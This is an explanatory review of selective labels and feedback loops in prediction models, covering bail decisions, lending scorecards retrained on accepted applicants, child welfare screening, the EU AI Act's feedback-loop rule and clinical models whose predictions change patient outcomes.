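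A random draw can also give two people with the same record different decisions. This is easier to defend when the lender would otherwise have refused both, since the one who loses the draw is no worse off than without it. Consent is a harder problem, because the South African applicants did not know that chance had played a part in the decision, and telling them might have changed who took the loan or how they repaid it.

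Lenders can limit the harm by offering smaller loans or collecting debts more gently, but the outcomes may then differ from those on a normal loan. They can also exclude people who are already deep in debt, as the South African lender did. That protects the applicants most likely to be hurt, but the lender then has to make assumptions about how those applicants would have repaid.

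## Evidence from decision makers who differ in strictness

A lender can approve rejected applicants at random to see whether they repay, but a court could hardly release defendants at random. Courts may already have similar evidence, because some judges are stricter than others. If courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, the lenient judges release people like those the strict judges jail, and the court sees what those people do after release.

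Most of this research concerns bail hearings in the United States. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, and only released defendants can fail to appear. Suppose two judges hear similar cases, but one releases 90% of defendants and the other 70%. The first judge's records then include outcomes for many people whom the second would have jailed.

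### Making a lenient judge's decisions stricter

In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues use this difference to compare a model with human judges. Their method, *contraction*, works as follows:

1. Find the most lenient judge among those who hear comparable cases.
2. Use the model to rank everyone that judge released, from riskiest to safest.
3. Choose a lower release rate, and remove the riskiest people until those who remain make up that share of the judge's whole caseload.
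4. Count the failures to appear among those who remain, and divide by the whole caseload.
5. Compare the result with the record of a judge who actually releases that share, again dividing failures by the whole caseload.

Suppose the lenient judge hears 100 cases and releases 90 people, 18 of whom fail to appear. To simulate a 70% release rate, the analyst removes the 20 released people whom the model ranks riskiest. If 9 of those 20 had failed to appear, 9 failures remain per 100 defendants. Removing 20 people at random would have left about 14. If a stricter judge released 70 of 100 similar defendants and 12 failed to appear, using the model's ranking led to 3 fewer failures per 100 defendants.

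The method only removes people whose outcomes the court recorded, so the analyst never has to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. Because it never adds people, it gives no estimate for release rates above the lenient judge's 90%.

The 9 failures also result from the lenient judge and the model together, because the 10 people whom the judge jailed stay in jail even if the model would have released some of them. Suppose the model, choosing 30 of the 100 alone, would have released 4 of those 10 and jailed 4 more of the people the judge released. If 2 of those extra 4 were among the 9 who failed to appear, the model alone would have had between 7 and 11 failures, depending on what the 4 people in jail would have done. This uncertainty is smaller when the judge is more lenient.

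The comparison with the stricter judge is fair only if both judges get similar defendants. If the lenient judge mostly works on days with minor charges, the model will look better than it is. The comparison also assumes that judges affect the outcome only by releasing or jailing people. Money bail partly breaks this assumption. Defendants who have paid bail can lose it by failing to appear, so the people released by a judge who sets higher bail may be more likely to come to court.

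Finally, 100 cases per judge is far too few to measure a difference of 3 failures per 100. The 95% margin of error would be about 8.5 failures per 100 either way, compared with about 2.7 if each judge had heard 1,000 cases. A judge with few cases may also seem the most lenient only because those cases happened to be unusually easy.

### Bail decisions in New York City

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied this idea to 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They set aside 203,338 cases for a final check, trained a gradient boosting model on 443,751 and tested it on 110,938. The model used each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record to predict failure to appear, the only risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those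 released failed to appear.

Which judge heard a case in New York depended largely on who was working that day, although judges were not formally assigned at random. Kleinberg and colleagues compared cases from the same borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week. Within these groups, defendants' recorded characteristics did not appear related to how lenient the judge was. This makes it more plausible that lenient and strict judges also saw defendants with similar unrecorded characteristics, but it cannot prove it.

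To get enough cases, they pooled judges into fifths by leniency, using only groups with at least five judges. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants and the strictest released 60.6%. They then used the model to choose which of the defendants released by the most lenient fifth to jail, and compared the results with those of the stricter judges.

| Compared with the most lenient fifth | Second most lenient fifth | Average of the four stricter fifths |
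|---|---|---|
| Extra defendants jailed by the judges | 6.6 points | 13.0 points |
| Resulting fall in failures to appear | 9.9% | 18.7% |
| Fall if the model had chosen the same number | 20.1% | 32.9% |
| Extra jailing the model needed to match the judges | 2.8 points | 6.3 points |

The stricter judges did not simply jail the next-riskiest people. The second fifth of judges could have made all their extra detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

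The lenient judges might have had some special skill, such as spotting bad risks from defendants' behaviour in court, that made the model look good. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained another model only on people the lenient judges had released, and used it to predict outcomes for people the stricter judges had released. These predictions would have been too low if the lenient judges had been unusually good at screening, but they were about right.

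The study's best-known estimates come from a different calculation, which supposes that the model made every decision. Failures to appear would have fallen by about 25% with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail could have fallen by about 42% with no more failures to appear. The model would have released some people whom the judges jailed, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved. Kleinberg and colleagues assigned them the outcomes of released defendants with similar records, which amounts to assuming that outcomes are missing at random.

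They then tested how much this assumption mattered. In the most pessimistic version, everyone whom even the most lenient judges would have jailed misses court if released, and the gains shrink to about 14% fewer failures to appear or 19% fewer people in jail. Most of the reduction in failures came from jailing high-risk people whom the judges had released, which requires no assumption about missing outcomes. For example, judges released almost half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

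Kleinberg and colleagues found smaller gains, of 18.8% and 24.5%, for 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties. Those data do not identify the judges, so no natural experiment supports this result. All the estimates also assume that judges would follow the model's recommendations.

### Whether the judges had other aims

Judges may care about more than whether defendants return to court. One judge may jail a low-risk defendant out of fear of violence, while another releases a high-risk defendant who would otherwise lose a job. A model can then predict failure to appear better than the judges do without making better decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem *omitted payoff bias*, and they chose to study bail partly because the law gives judges a narrow aim.

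Kleinberg and colleagues also tested the model against other aims that judges might have. With the same number of people in jail, ranking defendants by their risk of failing to appear would also have reduced re-arrests by 11.1% and re-arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%. The model did not use race, but Black and Hispanic defendants would have made up 90.1% of those jailed, compared with 88.9% under the judges. When the researchers required the model to match the judges' figures for each group, it kept almost all of its advantage.

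Kleinberg and colleagues' data did not include employment or family circumstances, so for these they relied on a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia. Researchers randomly chose eight of 16 judges to receive guidelines based on statistical predictions. Those judges' decisions moved towards the guidelines, and Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who were already achieving their aims would have ignored the guidelines. This is weaker evidence than the rest, because a judge might follow official guidelines out of deference or to avoid blame.

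Later work on the same New York decisions tries to allow for aims that nobody can observe. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) defines a systematic prediction mistake as one that comes from misjudging the risk of a group of defendants rather than from a judge's preferences, such as leniency towards the young. According to Courthouse News' *can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan found that at least 32% of the city's judges made decisions inconsistent with expected utility maximisation, the standard economic model in which a person weighs each possible outcome by its probability and by how much they care about it.

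Judges, like loan officers, see things that are missing from the data. The example lender's staff used such information well, but Kleinberg and colleagues found signs that judges in New York used it badly. They trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions from the recorded characteristics alone, without data on failures to appear. When they used the model to choose the second fifth's extra detentions, failures fell by 13.4%, compared with 9.9% when the judges chose. Whatever led judges to depart from their usual pattern seems, on average, to have made their decisions worse.

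### Cases on which every expert agrees

Contraction cannot help with people whom even the most lenient judge would jail. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. There is no overlap for such cases, so re-weighting does not work either. The paper's solution is to trust the experts when they consistently agree:

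1. Fit a model that predicts the experts' decisions. This is possible for every case, because the decisions are always on record.
2. Find the cases in which experts almost never make the decision that would reveal the outcome. The paper used a predicted probability below 5%.
3. Give those cases the outcome that the experts' decision implies.
4. Fit the final model to these cases and the ones with real outcomes. Re-weight the real outcomes if necessary.

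In lending, this would mean labelling rejects as bad only when nearly every loan officer would have refused them. It is a more careful version of labelling every reject as bad.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the method on data from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first report about each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which reports to investigate. The outcome was whether the authorities placed the child outside the home within two years, which is known only for investigated reports. The method made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because there were few reports that workers were almost certain to dismiss.

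The method helped considerably when De-Arteaga and colleagues altered the data so that workers dismissed many more reports. But they also set the outcome of every dismissed report to "no placement", which made every dismissal correct. The test therefore shows that the method can pass on correct expert knowledge, but it gives no evidence that the workers' knowledge is correct.

Apparent agreement among experts may also come from one person. If the same worker handles every night call and always dismisses a certain kind of call, a model will confidently predict dismissal even though nobody else has considered such a call. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, estimate how much each prediction would change if one expert's past decisions counted slightly more. They treat a confident prediction as agreement only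 if it does not depend heavily on one or a few experts.

This version also learns from cases that experts consistently consider serious. Placement outside the home is only one sign of risk, and a family may need other help. In the 2021 study, a model trained on placements missed some children whom call workers treated as high-risk. Adding the workers' consistent judgements made the model significantly more precise for these cases.

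However, if experts share a mistake, a model trained with this method learns it too. Suppose workers dismiss all 100 reports of a certain kind, although 30 of the children are in danger. The augmented data would record all 100 children as safe. A model trained on those data would learn to dismiss such reports, and a model that correctly estimated the risk at 30% would score worse when tested on the same data. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that observed data alone cannot show whether experts agree because they are right. They suggest checking whether the experts' consistent decisions differ between demographic groups, but a difference would not prove bias, and the check would miss a mistake that affected all groups equally.

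The problem is especially serious when acting on a prediction makes it come true. Doctors who expect a comatose patient not to recover may withdraw life support. If they are too pessimistic about a certain kind of patient, none of those patients will survive to reveal the error. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) points out that weighting and imputation cannot supply these patients' true outcomes, and that the assumptions these methods need are hard to justify when doctors' predictions determine which outcomes are observed.

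### Accuracy and fairness with missing outcomes

A court or an employer may also have to show that no equally accurate rule would be fairer. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) examine when this can be shown despite missing outcomes. They describe each rule by its error in each of two groups and the gap between the groups on a measure of fairness. A rule is on the *fairness-accuracy frontier* if no other rule is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one.

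If outcomes are missing at random and there is overlap, re-weighting the observed outcomes identifies the frontier exactly for any measure of error or fairness that meets basic mathematical conditions.

Without any assumption about why outcomes are missing, the data give only a range of possible frontiers. For this case, Liu, Molinari and Velez consider a yes-or-no outcome. They measure error by the share of wrong decisions, and unfairness by the difference between the groups in how often they receive a given decision. This measure of unfairness does not depend on the missing outcomes, so only the two error rates are uncertain. Their result still requires some observed outcomes of both types for every kind of case, so it does not cover defendants whom every judge jails.

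Even so, a range can sometimes settle whether to replace a rule. Suppose the current rule and an alternative disagree about 100 defendants in each group. The court has outcomes for 60 of them, and the alternative was right about 55 and the current rule about 5. If the current rule is right about all 40 others, the alternative still wins by 55 to 45, and any other assumption would increase its lead. Apart from sampling error, the court can conclude that the alternative is more accurate without knowing the missing outcomes.

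Liu, Molinari and Velez prove a general version of this. If the current rule cannot be on the frontier even when every missing outcome counts in its favour, then a single alternative rule is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Their October 2026 draft does not yet apply the results to real data, and they are still working on a statistical test for the case without assumptions.

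### When one model makes every decision

An organisation that replaces its judges or loan officers with one model and one threshold loses this natural experiment. Everyone with the same record gets the same decision, so the organisation can't learn from similar cases that were decided more leniently. The operator can still use contraction to find out what would have happened under stricter decisions, by using a new model to remove some of the cases that the old one accepted. But the result measures how the two models perform together. Treating it as the new model's own performance would repeat the mistake that Hand and Adams found in comparisons of scorecards.

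Changes to the system can supply some of the missing variation. Suppose a lender lowers its cut-off in July and accepts 100 more of every 1,000 applicants, 35 of whom default. To conclude that 35% of similar applicants would have defaulted before July, it needs several things to have stayed the same:

- Applicants with a given score are as risky as before. The lower cut-off has not attracted a different kind of applicant, and the lender did not choose July because it expected better repayment.
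- The economy, the loan terms and the definition of default have not changed.
- The scoring model is the same, so that a given score still has the same meaning.

The lender can partly check this using applicants above the old cut-off, whom it accepted both before and after July. If their default rate rose from 12% to 15%, the 35% is probably too high for the earlier period. The lender still learns nothing about applicants below the new cut-off.

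A new version of a model reveals outcomes when it accepts cases that the old version would have refused. To identify these cases, the operator must run both versions on every case and keep both results. Comparing periods before and after the switch requires the same stability as a change of cut-off. If both versions make decisions during the same period, the choice of version for each case must be unrelated to risk. An operator that tries the new version on its best customers first will learn only about them. Versions trained on similar data may also refuse mostly the same people, so their agreement may reflect a shared error, as agreement among experts can.

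When a new system reaches some places before others, such as branches of a bank, researchers can compare places with and without it in the same month. This removes the effect of anything that changes equally everywhere. The comparison requires the order of the rollout to be unrelated to how outcomes would have changed anyway, which is doubtful if struggling branches get the system first. It also requires that applicants refused by one branch do not go to another that still uses the old system, and that branches do not introduce other changes at the same time. Liu, Raji and colleagues note that courts have often adopted risk assessment tools during wider reforms of prosecution, which makes it hard to tell how much the tools reduced jail populations.

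Appeals can reveal a few more outcomes, because a successful appeal reverses a refusal. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Selective Confounding* (2023) uses appeals in a method for child placement decisions, but the method also needs several decision makers. With a single model, the people who appeal and win are likely to be better risks than the others it refused, so their outcomes cannot be treated as representative of the whole refused group.

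## Simulations of models retrained on the outcomes they allow

When a single model makes every decision, its decisions determine the data used to train the next model. For example, a lender uses a scorecard to choose borrowers, waits to see who repays, and fits the next scorecard to the results. The lender can correct only mistaken approvals, because these results don't show which rejected applicants would have repaid.

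In a simulation, researchers know every outcome, including those hidden from the model. They can run the loop for hundreds of rounds and compare the model with an *oracle*, a version trained on everyone's outcomes. But they also have to decide how the simulated applicants behave, so a simulation can show what retraining does to a given population, but not whether real applicants resemble it.

### When predictions change the population

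A model can change its future data even if no outcomes are missing, as when a bank charges more interest to applicants it considers risky. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions *performative* when they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. The usual response is to keep retraining, which they formalise as *repeated risk minimisation*:

θ_{t+1} = arg min_θ E_{Z∼D(θ_t)} ℓ(Z; θ).

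Here θ_t is the model in use at round *t*, D(θ_t) is the population of characteristics and outcomes that results from using it, and ℓ is the loss, a measure of prediction error. Each new model is the one with the lowest loss on the population that the previous model produced. A model that retraining no longer changes is *performatively stable*.

Suppose a group's default rate is 18% plus a tenth of its predicted risk, because the bank charges more interest when it predicts more risk. If the bank predicts 18%, then 19.8% default. It retrains and predicts 19.8%, and 19.98% default. The prediction eventually settles at 20%. If each extra point of predicted risk added more than a point of defaults, retraining would move the prediction further from the stable value each round. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and sufficiently curved, and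 if small changes to the model make only small changes to the population. A stable model doesn't necessarily have the smallest error after deployment, since a different model might produce a population that is easier to predict.

### Retraining on accepts alone

The convergence result assumes that the bank sees everyone's outcomes. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that it can fail completely if the bank sees only those of accepted applicants. Their example has just two kinds of applicant, and predictions have no effect on the population:

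1. One characteristic, *x*, equals 1 for 10% of applicants and −1 for the other 90%. All of them would repay.
2. The model predicts a repayment probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θ*x*)). Its only weight, θ, can be anything from 0 to a maximum, *B*. The lender accepts anyone with a predicted probability of at least 50%.
3. With everyone's outcomes, the best weight is 0. A higher weight improves the predictions for the 10% but makes them worse for the 90%.
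4. If θ starts even slightly above 0, the lender accepts only people with *x* = 1. They all repay, so retraining raises θ to *B*, as far as possible from the right answer.

With *B* = 5, the results are as follows.

| | Trained on everyone (θ = 0) | Retrained on accepts (θ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted repayment, *x* = 1 | 50% | 99.3% |
| Predicted repayment, *x* = −1 | 50% | 0.7% |
| Average loss where *x* = 1 | 0.69 | 0.007 |
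| Average loss for all applicants | 0.69 | 4.5 |

The model looks almost perfect to the lender, but it refuses 90% of applicants, all of whom would have repaid. More rounds of retraining don't help, because the model never accepts anyone with *x* = −1.

The example is artificial. Its model has no constant term, so it can't represent the fact that everyone repays, and even the oracle's best prediction is 50%. A lender that started at exactly θ = 0 would accept everyone and stay there. The example proves that retraining on accepted applicants has no general guarantee, but it gives little indication of how far an ordinary scorecard would drift.

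### Training against a range of possible outcomes

Valdrighi and colleagues propose using real outcomes for accepts and a range of possible repayment rates, from *l* to *u*, for each kind of reject. Let ℓ₀ be the model's loss if the applicant defaults, ℓ₁ the loss if the applicant repays, and Δ = ℓ₁ − ℓ₀. If the true repayment rate is *q*, the expected loss is ℓ₀ + *q*Δ, which is largest at one end of the range. The method replaces it with

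ℓ₀ + log(e^(*l*Δ) + e^(*u*Δ)).

This is always above the larger of the two extremes but, unlike a strict maximum, has no sharp corners, so it is easier to minimise.

The smoothing also makes the method less cautious than the name "worst-case loss" suggests. If the model could separately fit a group of rejects whose repayment rate lies between 16% and 24%, a strict worst case would lead it to predict 24%, while the smoothed version would give about 20%, near the middle of the range. With a range of 0% to 100%, both would give 50%. In practice, the method works much like parcelling.

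The method narrows the range by assuming that similar applicants have similar repayment rates. Suppose the rate can change by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of distance between two applicants' characteristics. If accepted applicants of one kind repay half the time, the repayment rate of rejects two units away must be between 20% and 80%. The method makes this calculation for past accepts and keeps the tightest limits. It also assumes that the model's decisions depend only on recorded characteristics, so it doesn't account for staff overrides.

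For a logistic scorecard, the distance between the new weights and those an oracle would have chosen in the same round is at most

(*R*/γ) × E[(1 − *a*)(*u* − *l*)].

*R* is the largest possible length of an applicant's vector of characteristics, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and *a* is 1 for accepted applicants and 0 for rejected ones. If the lender refuses half of its applicants and the ranges are 8 percentage points wide on average, the expectation is 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04. The bound is smaller when the lender accepts more applicants or knows more about those it refuses.

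The errors can build up over many rounds, but only to a limit. Let κ be the largest one-round distance, and suppose each round of retraining on full data would shrink the distance to the stable model to at most a fraction η of its previous value. The method's distance from that model then eventually falls to κ/(1 − η) or less, which is twice κ if η is 0.5. Valdrighi and colleagues do not prove that the weights settle, so the weights might keep moving within that distance.

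### A simulated lender over 400 rounds

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method on a population based on US credit scores. In each of 400 rounds, the lender had data on 100,000 people and accepted those with a predicted repayment probability of at least 50%. Credit scores then rose for people who were more likely than not to repay and fell for everyone else, and they changed most for those to whom the model gave the highest predicted probabilities. The loss also included a penalty for giving Black and white applicants different average scores.

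The ranges for rejects soon narrowed to about 10 percentage points and ended at 8. The final weights were a distance of 0.212 from those of the stable model the oracle reached, closer than with any other method tested, and the loss was similar to the oracle's. These results are better evidence for the method than the formula is. The loss had guaranteed curvature only because of a small added penalty, so γ was small and the theoretical bound was loose.

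Older data from accepted applicants did not help, as a method trained on the three most recent rounds of accepts performed almost the same as one trained on only the latest. A method that combined predicted outcomes with re-weighting became unstable, probably because a strict cut-off leaves no overlap between accepts and rejects. In versions where the model affected credit scores more strongly, a method that repeatedly filled in rejects' outcomes matched the oracle's loss even though its weights were further from the stable model's. Lenders care more about losses than weights, so the distance to the stable model probably overstates the new method's advantage.

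The main results also assume that the lender knows the limit on how quickly repayment rates can change between similar applicants. It can't learn this limit from accepted applicants alone, because repayment rates may change faster among those it refuses. The final distance rose to 0.282 when Valdrighi and colleagues set the limit 50% too high, and fell to 0.159 when they set it 50% too low. With the limit too low, however, the guarantee may no longer hold, because some true rates could lie outside the ranges.

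They also estimated the limit from 2,000 randomly accepted applicants and got 0.287, compared with a true value of 0.15. The final distance was 0.363, and the loss rose by only 0.001. So even this method, designed to work without outcomes for rejects, benefits from some random approvals.

### A model that seems to improve

A lender that isn't looking for the problem may see its model getting better. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, simulated the loop with three sets of real loan and credit card data, from Taiwan, China and the United States:

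1. Draw between 6,000 and 60,000 people at random, and train a model on all their outcomes.
2. Draw a new random sample and accept those the model expects to repay.
3. Add the accepts and their outcomes to the training data, and retrain.
4. Repeat, and compare the result with an oracle that learns from everyone in each sample.

In nearly every test, the model's accuracy fell while the oracle's stayed about the same. The model accepted more people who would default. An observer could still easily conclude that it was improving, because it also accepted a growing share of the people who would repay, and the share of accepted people who repaid stayed the same or rose slightly.

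A later study, *The Illusion of Improvement* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2026), evaluated several reject inference methods on the same three sources of data. Accuracy rose over the retraining cycles, but *recall* of defaulters, the share of would-be defaulters that the model rejects, fell sharply. The two studies differ on accuracy, but in both the model became worse at rejecting people who would default.

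Accuracy and recall can move in opposite directions because most people repay. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants would default. As before, a repaid loan earns $100 and a default loses $300.

| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be defaulters rejected | 120 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Would-be repayers rejected | 130 of 800 | 10 of 800 |
| Accuracy | 79% | 83% |
| Recall of defaulters | 60% | 20% |
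| Profit | $43,000 | $31,000 |

The later model makes fewer mistakes, but more of them are expensive.

These models became too lenient, whereas the one in the two-point example became too strict. A likely reason is that the data began with a random sample and then gained only accepted applicants, who default less often. Both studies used models built from decision trees, which average over groups of similar people. As a group's safer members accumulate in the data, its estimated risk falls, and the model accepts more of the group's riskier members. So a lender can't assume the loop will always make its model too strict.

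The evidence has two weaknesses. Everyone in the three data sources had already received a loan or a credit card, so the simulated rejects are people whom a real lender had accepted. In the 2025 study, the best models predicted the outcomes of Lending Club loans with 97% accuracy, which is implausibly high for models that use only information available at application. Some of the characteristics were probably recorded after the loan began.

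Scarone and Baeza-Yates' remedy is to deliberately approve some applicants the model would reject. Approving none of them gave the best accuracy, but approving some made the model better at screening out defaulters. They found that approving 2% to 5% of rejects was enough to diagnose how serious the feedback loop was, at almost no cost, though 2% of the example lender's rejects is only nine people.

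### Fairness measured among accepts

Retraining can also hide unequal treatment. One common standard, *equality of opportunity*, requires a lender to accept the same share of creditworthy applicants from each group. Suppose each of two groups has 100 creditworthy applicants, and the lender accepts 90 from one and 50 from the other, a gap of 40 percentage points. If the lender looks only at people whose repayment it observed, it finds that it accepted 100% of creditworthy applicants in both groups, because everyone in that data was accepted.

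Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that this measure is always zero among accepts, whatever the true gap. Two other standards compare the groups' repayment rates or the accuracy of decisions about them. For these, a gap of zero among accepts doesn't guarantee a gap of zero overall.

Predicting the missing outcomes helps only if the errors balance. Suppose a model overestimates rejected applicants' repayment rates by 10 percentage points in both groups, but the lender rejects 60% of one group and 20% of the other. The estimated overall repayment rate is then 6 points too high for the first group and 2 points too high for the second, so the estimated gap between them is wrong by 4 points.

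Valdrighi and colleagues propose making decisions partly at random, re-weighting the observed outcomes, and penalising the system when the applicants it accepts become too different from those it rejects. They tested this in a simulated lending market where credit scores rose after repayment and fell after default. Four methods that used data only from accepted applicants had average true gaps in equality of opportunity of 0.30 to 0.41. The new method reduced the gap to 0.03, compared with 0.05 for a method that used everyone's outcomes.

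But simulated lenders made less money with the new method. Each started with 1,000 units and finished with 1,246, compared with about 1,625 with the methods that used only data on accepted applicants. The new method was also less successful in a simulation of school admissions, where neither it nor the method with full information met the target of 0.05.

### The European Union's rule on feedback loops

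Paragraph 4 of *Article 15* of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and must take measures against any feedback loops that remain. The Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

It is less clear whether the rule covers a scorecard that a bank refits once a year. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret it as applying to *online* learning, in which a model updates continuously as data arrive. They argue that other systems may still have to address feedback loops under paragraph 1, which requires appropriate and consistent accuracy throughout a system's lifecycle.

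Providers must also declare their systems' accuracy. Nolte and colleagues read the Act as requiring separate figures for the groups on which a system is meant to be used. For a credit model, these are groups of applicants, but Article 15 does not specify how to measure accuracy for those whose outcomes nobody observed.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that the amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026.

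## Clinical prediction models that change the outcomes they predict

Hospital staff may act on a model's prediction before anyone can see whether it was right, and this often changes the outcome. Lenders mostly have a different problem, which is that some outcomes are never observed.

### A useful alarm that looks poor

Suppose a hospital installs an alarm for patients who are about to deteriorate. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate without extra treatment. The alarm flags 150 patients, including 80 of those 100. Staff treat all 150 and prevent 60 of the 80 deteriorations.

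| | Without treatment | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations among the 150 flagged | 80 | 20 |
| Deteriorations among the 850 not flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity (share of deteriorations flagged) | 80% | 50% |
| Share of alarms that were right | 53% | 13% |
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.68 |

The alarm cut deteriorations from 100 to 40, but someone who checks it against the records will conclude that it misses half of all deteriorations and that seven of every eight alarms are false. Better treatment would make the alarm look even worse. If staff prevented 78 of the 80 deteriorations, only 1.3% of flagged patients would deteriorate, compared with 2.4% of the others, and the AUC would be 0.47, which is worse than guessing.

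Retraining on these records is dangerous. The new model would predict a 13% risk for patients like those flagged, instead of 53%. If staff act only on risks above 20%, the alarm would stop and the 60 deteriorations would no longer be prevented. The next set of records would show the 53% risk again, and retraining on them would bring the alarm back. The theory of retraining in the previous section rules out such swings only when small changes to a model have small effects on outcomes.

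*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes the same bias in a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors can book early follow-up appointments for high-risk patients. If the appointments work, fewer of the high-risk predictions come true. Low-risk predictions can look more accurate than they are, because doctors may also help some of the patients whom the model wrongly classifies as low risk.

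### Predictions that bring about the outcome

The records can also make a harmful model look good when its forecast of a poor outcome leads doctors to withhold treatment that would have helped. In an example from *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023), a cancer centre wants to spare some patients the side effects of radiotherapy near the end of life. It predicts six-month survival from how fast each tumour grows, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with slow-growing tumours, who tend to live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients it would help.

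Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and the centre used to treat them all with radiotherapy. In the slow-growing group, 60 survive six months with or without it. In the fast-growing group, 40 survive with it and 20 without. Under the new policy, 20 fewer patients survive, but the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when this can happen in a simple setting. Patients fall into two groups, the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and it now treats only the group whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. If using the model changes outcomes at all, the change in AUC indicates the following:

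| Whom the hospital now treats | Previous practice | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

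The alarm belongs in the first row of the table and the radiotherapy model in the last. In numerical experiments, this kind of harm occurred even when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. Real hospitals treat some patients and not others, so the table is not a reliable guide to a particular model, but it does show that a hospital cannot decide from AUC alone whether to keep a model.

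Calibration is more informative. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients it assigns a 30% risk go on to have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in their setting is calibrated before and after launch, using it has not changed anyone's outcome. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients for whom the change made no difference.

In both examples, a calibration check would reveal the change. The alarm predicted that 53% of flagged patients would deteriorate, and 13% did. The cancer model predicted that 40% of the fast-growing group would survive, and 20% did. The usual response is to recalibrate the model, but that would remove this evidence of the change. The cancer model would then correctly predict 20% survival, while the policy continued to cause that survival rate.

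### Recovery after cardiac arrest

Self-fulfilling predictions are a serious concern when doctors decide whether to withdraw life support from comatose patients. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked experts how these patients would have fared if treatment had continued.

One study included 2,391 patients at a US centre who were comatose after cardiac arrest. For 1,431 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered with full treatment. Most of these had died after doctors withdrew life support, and the rest had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, possibly after doctors had decided against more aggressive care. With full treatment, the share of good outcomes could be anywhere from 26%, if none of the 1,431 would have recovered, to 86%, if all of them would have.

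To narrow this down, 38 international experts reviewed the cases in small groups by video. Each independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued, using seven categories from "no chance" to more than 50%. All the reviewers put the chance below 1% in 36% of cases and at 1% or more in 16%. In the other 48%, they disagreed about whether the chance reached 1%.

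At least one expert reviewer saw some chance of recovery in 64% of cases, but in 86% of cases every reviewer put the chance below 10%. Even a 5% chance may matter a great deal to a family, and recording every such patient in the data set as a failure to recover amounts to setting that chance at zero.

When the experts unknowingly reviewed 34 cases again at least a year later, their answers typically did not change. They also reviewed 30 patients who had recovered, without being told the outcome, and never put the chance of recovery at 25% or less. But a panel that was too optimistic about every patient would also pass this test. The experts knew that the patients in the disputed cases had died, and they had trained in a field where doctors rarely see what happens when treatment continues.

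*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses these estimates to train and test models. Its 2,497 patients come from the same registry, and the outcome is known for 1,068 of them and hidden for 1,429. The table compares three versions of a neural network. The second and third give increasing weight to the experts' estimates and to patients known to have had poor outcomes.

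| Training | AUC, known outcomes | Squared error, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, hidden outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate weight on experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong weight on experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

These models' AUCs are too similar for a hospital to choose between them, but for patients with hidden outcomes, the first model's predicted chance of recovery differed from the experts' average by 41 percentage points. Its predictions were much more optimistic, probably because 68% of the patients it learned from had recovered.

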